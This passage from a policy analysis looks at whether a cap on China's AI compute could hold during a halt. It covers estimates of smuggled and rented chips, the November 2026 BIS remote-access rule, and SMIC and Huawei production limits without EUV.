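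Whether a ceiling on China's capability would hold therefore depends heavily on how much computing power dangerous capability takes. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, China already has enough chips on paper, and a ceiling would hold only if China failed to organise them. If it takes 10²⁸, China would have needed every chip it had in 2025 for about five months. At 10²⁹, the same chips would have needed four years, and a ceiling based on chips alone begins to look reliable, at least with present methods.

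American companies may already be training models with well beyond 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but little public information exists about the largest runs of 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) that developers often don't disclose the exact amounts. A government that wanted to set a ceiling in FLOP would first need those figures from the companies.

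### What a training total leaves out

A model's training total counts only the final training run. Before that run, developers experiment at various sizes, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on computing power for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). All research and development computing therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs alone. The gap is probably smaller in FLOP, because chips sit idle more of the time during experiments.

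This makes a ceiling easier to hold, because a country with just enough chips for the final run may not have enough for the experiments that show how to do it. A follower can skip some of those experiments by learning from the leader what works. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive, because MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's doesn't. In a halt, China would have this advantage only until it caught up with the most advanced American model. After that, it would have nobody to learn from and would need chips for its own failed experiments.

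Training totals are also a poor guide to how long reinforcement learning takes. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which chips do less efficiently than ordinary training, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for it. A developer that relied heavily on reinforcement learning would need its chips for much longer than its training total suggests. The 100-day calculations for Horinger and for China as a whole therefore overstate how much training such a developer could do in that time.

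Using the finished model also takes computing power. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. If a model uses a trillion parameters at a time and Horinger's chips run at 10% of their peak while producing text, the site could produce about 4 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 80,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each, though memory limits might reduce this considerably.

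Even 80,000 copies might get less AI research done than you might expect from their number. Running them would take up every chip on the site, and they would also need chips for experiments, just as human researchers do. A shortage of chips could therefore slow automated research in China well after China had trained a model capable of doing it.

Dangerous hacking, by contrast, would take little computing power. On the same assumptions, a thousand copies of an expert-level hacking model would take up little more than 1% of Horinger, and running around the clock they could do a great deal of damage. If China trained or stole such a model, export controls would do very little to limit its use.

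## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Chinese companies use many more foreign chips than the US government has licensed for sale to them. Smugglers bring some of these chips into China. Others stay in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies rent time on them, which was generally legal until November 2026. A halt that left China out would have to deal with both. Stricter controls would not remove chips already smuggled into China, but a rented chip is useful only while its owner keeps the connection open.

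### Estimating what nobody sees

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing power. It covers chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time.

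Smugglers have to divert each chip from the legal supply chain outside China and then sell it inside China. Epoch AI estimates how many chips are diverted and how many are sold.

For the end outside China, it lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the total has to come down. It then has to go up again, because most smuggling probably never comes to light:

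chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The middle of Epoch AI's assumptions for each case implies that about 150,000 of the allegedly smuggled H100-equivalents reached China. The true total would be about 600,000 if a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, 1.5 million if only a tenth does, and less than 200,000 if four-fifths does. Epoch AI repeats this kind of calculation many times with randomly drawn values and gets a median of 530,000.

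Most of the range comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, and the estimate of that share is close to a guess. Epoch AI's median of about 25% relies on studies of other hidden crimes, such as tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote puts the upper limit at 60%.

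Selling these chips is not a crime in China, so dealers advertise openly and reporters can count them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in mid-2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, which run from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate is 700,000, and the range reaches 2.3 million because the number of dealers and their sales are both so uncertain.

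The final estimate combines the two results, giving more weight to the alleged cases. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but they are not independent, because they include some of the same chips and both depend on what reporters happened to find.

Earlier estimates were lower. A CNAS study in late 2023 judged the trade fairly small but expected it to grow. Its next one, from CNAS (2025), put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and possibly anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk then extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. Epoch AI converted all of them to the same unit:

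| Year | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both borrowed from the CNAS model, so the similarity of the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates differ largely because they assume different chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total computing power tripled. Smugglers get more computing power per chip with each new generation, so a customs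 service that stops the same number of shipments every year will let more and more computing power through.

### Gaps in the trade records

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors. Customs officers in both the exporting and importing countries record the value of goods traded, and the two values should be close. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares these records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

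At the prices in the larger smuggling cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate, and all of it would have gone through one country. The gap doesn't show what was inside the servers, so it supports the estimate but doesn't prove it.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found a much bigger mismatch, with China reporting 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. This gap does not prove smuggling, because China records the country of origin while Taiwan records the country it ships to, so even a server sent legally from Taiwan to China through Malaysia produces a mismatch. The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000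 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026, which would mean smuggling continued at roughly the 2025 rate or faster. It also says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. This is well above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure comes a year later, so the two may not conflict. Some of the SemiAnalysis data is private, and outsiders can't check it.

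### Prosecutions and seizures

Two operations account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, all in April and May 2025, but other passages suggest they think at least half of the total reached China.

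The other is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them.

The cases with firmer proof are far smaller. In a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global, 1,776 chips were believed to have reached China.

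If a few big operations carry most of the trade, investigators who missed just one could undercount the total by 100,000 H100-equivalents or more. But governments would also find a few big operations easier to stop than thousands of students with chips in their luggage. Epoch AI notes that disrupting several large operations may already have reduced the flow, though the SemiAnalysis figures for 2026 show little sign of a reduction.

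Border seizures have been tiny by comparison. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October 2026 seizure of servers that the sender had declared as electric components. The shipment was worth less than 0.5% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian trade records.

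Public purchasing records show even less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year. The sellers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars.

### Training on chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad without smuggling anything. It signs a contract with a data centre in a country such as Malaysia, sends its code and training data over the internet, and runs the job from its office in China. The chips stay in Malaysia, but the company downloads the finished model, which is what matters to anyone worried about dangerous AI. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive.

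Some companies have carried data abroad by hand. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there. They planned to bring the finished models home.

US law allowed this because of how BIS defined an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion. BIS decided then that selling computing time over a network did not count as an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. In 2009 this was a reasonable way to keep export rules out of ordinary cloud computing, but after 2022 it let Chinese companies rent chips that they could not legally buy.

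The number of chips Chinese companies rent abroad is even harder to estimate than the number smuggled. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound this number. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million, and then the chips leading American AI developers were using, which left about 11 million. After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, King arrived at 9 million that Chinese companies could in principle have rented.

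Nobody thinks they rented close to that many. King added up the deals that journalists and companies had reported and got a lower limit of about 670,000 H100-equivalents. King thinks the real number is probably near that if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about a million. King estimates that even the lower number adds over 60% to the computing power China has at home. It adds about a third to the total of about 2 million that includes smuggled chips.

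The central estimates are 660,000 for smuggling and 670,000 for rental. If both are about right, roughly half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies around the start of 2026 came from chips that were smuggled past the controls or that the controls did not cover. Both estimates are uncertain, and some of the reported rental deals may have been for capacity still under construction. Even so, the controls as governments ran them held China back considerably less than the written rules suggest.

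No regulator has a full count of the chips Chinese companies rent abroad because nobody has had to provide one. Cloud companies know who pays them, but as far as King is aware they don't report Chinese use to the US government. A customer's name may not show who is using the chips if the customer is a subsidiary registered in Singapore or a reseller with clients of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the identity checks banks carry out, even to learn how companies are getting round its existing rules.

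### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued an "interim final rule" on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. This type of rule lets an agency skip most of the usual process. Agencies often keep it for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may still change.

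According to the text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company or any of its foreign subsidiaries. They did not need one just because a Malaysian buyer, for example, had Chinese tenants. They now need one if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About twenty countries, including China, are under such an embargo.

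"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, a little less than training DeepSeek-V3 took. They would pass the limit in MIRI's draft agreement in 38 days.

A company could not legally stay under the threshold by splitting a large training run across many sites and renting 700 chips at each. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole, and a single run across several sites would need such links. Performing 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 380 sites, each just below the threshold. Work that doesn't require sites to exchange data, such as small experiments or running a finished model for customers, is much easier to split up.

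The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later takes on large Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of these older arrangements contestable, which suggests that any penalties for past conduct could end up in court.

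A separate part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies based in the United States are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and the department says it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

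### Doubts about enforcement

The rule depends on what sellers know about their customers. BIS tells sellers to investigate who owns and controls each customer, but the companies that diverted chips in the past were often set up to look like ordinary buyers, and someone renting chips can use a front company too. Rentals are also harder to check than shipments. A customs officer can open a crate, but an inspector at a data centre can't tell by looking at the machines whose code they are running.

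BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products or videos for each user, saying they don't pose the same threat. But the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and the data centre's owner may not be able to tell which its tenant is doing. A large Chinese internet company with a real recommender business would have a good excuse for renting a lot of chips.

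BIS will also review licence applications for these data centres case by case. This flexibility may be sensible for the rule's present purpose, but it would be a serious weakness in a ceiling, because a later administration could approve large rentals without changing the rule.

Chips inside the United States may be the largest gap. The rule controls exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that an American company installs in Texas. Nanos and colleagues write that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American companies also own most of the chips in King's 9 million. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 but which has not become law, would give BIS power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act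 Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that a perceived gap in the bureau's authority helped the bill pass the House.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries and no measure of success. The criticism is fair, because without a count of rented chips before the rule, nobody will be able to tell how much the rule reduced their number. BIS may also be less committed to this rule than usual, since it says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

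Even so, companies reacted before BIS had punished anyone. On 13 November, before the rule was public, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that lenders had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of the firm's research.

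Banks and suppliers may enforce export controls better than inspectors do, because they lose a lot of money if they finance or supply a project that Washington then cuts off. But their caution could fade within a year if BIS approves most applications or never penalises anyone.

### What each leak would supply during a halt

If the controlling states stopped their own AI development tomorrow and tried to hold China at its current level, the chips already smuggled into China would stay there, because no export rule can recover them. At Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025, and running at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Even the bottom of Epoch's range, 290,000, is enough for 10²⁷ FLOP, Greenblatt's guess at the training compute for Claude Mythos Preview. Dealers sold many of the chips in lots of a few hundred, so they are probably scattered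 among many owners, and Beijing would have to gather them before using them for one large run.

New smuggling would matter more the longer the halt went on. At the 2025 rate of 480,000 H100-equivalents a year, China would gain another 290,000 in about seven months. If enforcement stopped 90% of the smuggling, the same gain would take six years. That would probably be good enough for a halt of two or three years. Over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, even the remaining smuggling would add a great many chips, although some of the older ones would fail.

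A halt would affect smuggling in ways that are hard to predict. If the controlling states also stopped making more powerful chips, smugglers would no longer benefit from growth in computing power per chip, which nearly doubled in 2025 on Epoch AI's figures. Governments that thought human survival was at stake would presumably spend more on catching smugglers. But about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, nearly all of them outside China, and a halt might leave many of these idle and their owners short of money and keen to sell. If 1% of that stock were smuggled into China each year, China would gain 200,000 H100-equivalents a year. Registering chips, or building in a way to check their location, would help a good deal to prevent this.

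Rented chips are much easier to cut off than smuggled ones. A customer loses the computing power as soon as the data centre closes its account, and a government could order every data centre in its territory to close such accounts within days. It would first have to find the accounts, which is why the missing count matters. Every other country with many chips would also have to give the same order, including Malaysia, Indonesia and others outside the group that controls the supply chain. Their main reason to agree would be that they depend on that group for new chips and repairs.

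Announcing a halt months in advance would give Chinese companies a reason to rent as many foreign chips as they could before the cut-off, because any model they had trained by then would already be in China.

The controlling states might allow some rental for purposes that seem harmless, such as running existing models for customers. This would still help Chinese training, because a company that serves customers from Malaysia can use more of its chips in China for training. SemiAnalysis expects the November rule to push Chinese developers towards training at home and running their models on chips overseas.

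## Making processors in China without the best machines

If the controlling states cut off smuggled and rented chips, China would have to rely on chips it makes itself. Huawei designs more of these than any other Chinese company, and SMIC, China's largest contract manufacturer, is the main source of processor dies. SMIC has no EUV machines, and the controls restrict its access to the better DUV machines and to many tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It still makes AI processors, using older machines and a slower method. Whether a ceiling could hold depends partly on how many processors SMIC can make this way and how long China will lack better machines.

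### Printing a layer in several passes

Chipmakers label their processes with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". A smaller number means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, fit into the same area, though the labels no longer match any measurement on the chip. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones. It uses EUV machines for the finest layers because these machines can print very small features in one exposure.

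Immersion DUV machines can print a 28 nm-class layer in one exposure. To make anything much finer, SMIC uses multipatterning, which splits a layer's pattern into two or more coarser ones. The factory prints the first pattern and etches it into the wafer, then applies a fresh light-sensitive coating and prints the second in the gaps. TSMC used this method to make its first 7 nm chips, so it is known to work.

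Making a layer in several passes is slow, however. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). If a layer takes four passes, the machine can finish that layer on only about 80 wafers an hour, and SMIC can't simply buy more machines to make up the difference. Each pass must also line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and every extra round of coating and etching can introduce defects.

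SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made with it. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage until at least 2030. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that SMIC's chips are also less energy-efficient.

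The twofold gap matters less for capping China's AI capability than for preserving a lead over China, because older processes can still produce capable AI chips. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, used a 7 nm process.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A large die is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. If defects fall on the wafer at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that work is

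yield = e^(−defect density × area)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density. Epoch AI's report includes an illustration that assumes 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a phone processor with an area of 137 mm². That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density:

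910C die: e^(−0.26 × 6.65) ≈ 18%

950 die: e^(−0.26 × 4.00) ≈ 35%

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Working dies per wafer | Yield at 0.13 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 320 | 84% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 50 | 59% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 14 | 42% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 8 | 35% |

After allowing for waste around the edge, a standard 300 mm wafer would supply enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Part of the difference is that each 950 contains less silicon, but Huawei would still get about twice as much working silicon from a wafer of 950s as from a wafer of 910Cs.

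Huawei could use the larger dies in 2025 because TSMC had made many of them. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls. The report projected that this stock would run out by about the middle of 2026. Since then, Huawei has had to depend much more on SMIC's yields.

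Analysts were slow to see that smaller dies might be enough to make data-centre chips. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that N+3 would not be viable for these chips, because large dies would have low yields. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already mass-producing a version of the 950 with N+3 dies by then. In May 2026, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) concluded that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

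The formula somewhat underestimates the number of usable dies, since a designer can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. By the same formula, if SMIC halved its defect density through practice, it would get two-thirds more working 950 dies from the same machines. The controls on inspection tools may slow this improvement, but they can't prevent it.

### How many advanced wafers SMIC can make

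Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, whose sources said that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably a month, in early 2026. Part of the gap may be because Nikkei counted output while Patel and colleagues counted capacity, and the two may also define "advanced" differently.

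Chinese targets are far higher. Nikkei's sources spoke of 100,000 wafers within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The bank UBS had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 a month by the end of 2027, according to the news aggregator Improve the News. Some of the growth would come from factories dedicated to Huawei. TrendForce (2025) reported that the Financial Times expected three to open by the end of 2026, and together they might eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. The targets are poor evidence of what China will achieve, because they depend on machines it may not be able to get.

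Even the lowest estimate, 20,000 wafers a month, allows for a lot of AI chips. At 50 working dies per wafer, making a million Ascend 950s a year would take about 3,300 wafers a month. With twice the defect density, it would take about 9,300, still less than half of that estimate. Patel and colleagues therefore argued that memory had replaced SMIC as the bottleneck. Liang and Li (2026) disagreed in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, calling SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

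Both views may be right about different things. Fifteen companies want SMIC's advanced wafers, and in 2025 SMIC used only a small share of them for Huawei's AI chips because phone processors made better business sense. If the Chinese government badly wanted AI chips, it could order SMIC to make fewer phone processors.

### Imported machines and Chinese replacements

These wafers are made on foreign machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When the forecast was written, Dutch controls still allowed China to import one capable immersion model, the NXT:1980Di. Patel and colleagues say that machines in this family can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably finer ones if a government is willing to subsidise slow production and low yields.

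Chinese companies have also had plenty of warning. Japan and the Netherlands have often adopted matching equipment rules about six months after the United States did, or not at all, and Chinese buyers have used the gap to order years' worth of tools. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024, according to an industry count cited by Tom's Hardware.

China can keep using the chipmaking machines it already has only as long as someone can repair them. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, in case Western governments ban servicing. An effective servicing ban would reduce production from machines already in China, which a ban on sales cannot do.

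China's substitutes are weakest in lithography. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share was above 40% in etching and deposition but only 18% in lithography, where their tools were mostly for older chips and packaging. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers also supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings used in DUV machines in China.

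By July 2026, a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML deploys roughly 130 in a typical year. The Chinese machine can reportedly reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but Reuters' source said that it needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that making a handful of machines is very different from reliable production over thousands of wafers.

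Many critical parts of the Aishengna machine come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. SMEE, an older Chinese toolmaker, says more than 90% of the key components in its own systems for printing wafers are Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Even so, one missing lens or laser can stop a machine, and the parts China still imports are likely to be the hardest to make.

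Forecasts for Chinese DUV machines vary widely. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines between 2028 and 2031. The AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use at 7 nm around 2035. One of its methods matches the best Chinese prototype of 2025 to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML and its customers took another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm, so at the same pace China would get there between 2033 and 2036.

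That forecast is stricter than UBS's because it requires the machines to be in commercial use at 7 nm. This may be too strict a test for judging the limit on what China could produce. A commercial factory has to make money, but a government trying to escape an embargo could run machines with poor yields for years.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had worked on it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), a summary of the Reuters investigation. The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It can generate EUV light, but as of August 2026 Tom's Hardware had found no report that it had exposed a wafer.

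The light source is one of the main obstacles. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that a company called Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt source in October 2026. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, and ASML's production machines use about 600. A 15-watt source would need about forty times as long as ASML's to deliver the light required for the same wafer coating. China also has to match Western suppliers' precision mirrors, which the Reuters investigation, reprinted by StratNews Global, singled out as a particular difficulty.

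Published dates for Chinese EUV run from 2028 to 2044, partly because they refer to different achievements.

| Who gives the date | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| Reuters' sources | Prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | "Pre-commercial" machines | By 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Mass production of its light source | 2029 to 2031 |
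| UBS | China develops EUV machines | Probably not before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | 2037 to 2044 |

Working chips from a prototype would not add much computing power. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on this history, judging the Chinese prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. Those machines came 12 to 14 years before TSMC's first 5 nm production in 2020, and the same gap counted from 2025 would put comparable Chinese production in 2037 to 2039. A second calculation uses the 23 years from the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a national goal, gives 2038, and adding them to 2021, when serious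 work began, gives 2044.

ASML is the only company that has done this, so the forecast relies on a single case. China has the advantage of knowing what worked. For example, it can skip xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets and spend more freely than a private company. AI may speed up the engineering as well. But ASML had the world's best suppliers of lenses and lasers, and could test its machines at TSMC.

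Korean experts also doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, thinks the announcements may be meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. Ahn had yet to hear of anyone using the DUV machine that China claimed to have a few years earlier in mass production.

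Large-scale EUV production before the mid-2030s therefore looks unlikely. But SMIC can keep making more AI chips without EUV as long as it has enough DUV machines.

### Stacking one layer of logic on another

Huawei plans to make denser chips without better lithography by bonding one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Signals that would have crossed the chip on long wires can take a short vertical path, which saves time and power. Huawei says its first partly folded phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area and uses 41% less power. The company aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

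Huawei's roadmap doesn't include a folded AI chip until 2030, when the Ascend 990 is due. The company has since moved another chip, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The article mentions no change to the 2030 date.

Large dies are much harder to stack than small ones. If a factory bonds two whole wafers, it can't discard the faulty dies first, so a stack works only if both of its dies happen to be good. At the defect density assumed earlier, about half of the phone processor stacks would work, but only 12% of stacks made from dies the size of the Ascend 950's. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack, and an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

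The export controls do little to prevent this. Epoch AI found that they leave out most of the tools for bonding two layers. One important supplier, EV Group, is Austrian, so governments that wanted to control these tools would also need Austria's help. At Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

LogicFolding would still do less for China's total computing power than its density figures suggest. Each layer of a chip takes up its own wafer area, so stacking doesn't increase the number of transistors SMIC can make. Its main benefit would be faster, more efficient chips, which would make large training runs easier to organise.

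### Whether the controls sped up China's own industry

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build the industry they were supposed to hold back. The growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 partly supports this. YMTC, a memory maker, bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022, and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei began supporting Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier, founded in 2021. Global Times regularly makes the same case as the critics. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, credited both demand for computing power and tighter American controls with speeding up self-sufficiency.

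The controls seem to have had this effect mainly by giving Chinese toolmakers customers. A lithography company needs a working factory to test its machines on real wafers, and Chinese factories used to avoid domestic machines. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine. SMIC had little reason to try one while it could buy from ASML, but by September 2025 it was testing one.

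China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls. It founded the lithography company SMEE in 2002 as part of a state technology programme, began another lithography push in 2008 and made EUV a national goal in 2015. These efforts produced very little in advanced lithography, which suggests that money and ambition were not enough. Patel and colleagues argue that selling China more chips would not weaken its drive for self-sufficiency. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) similarly call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

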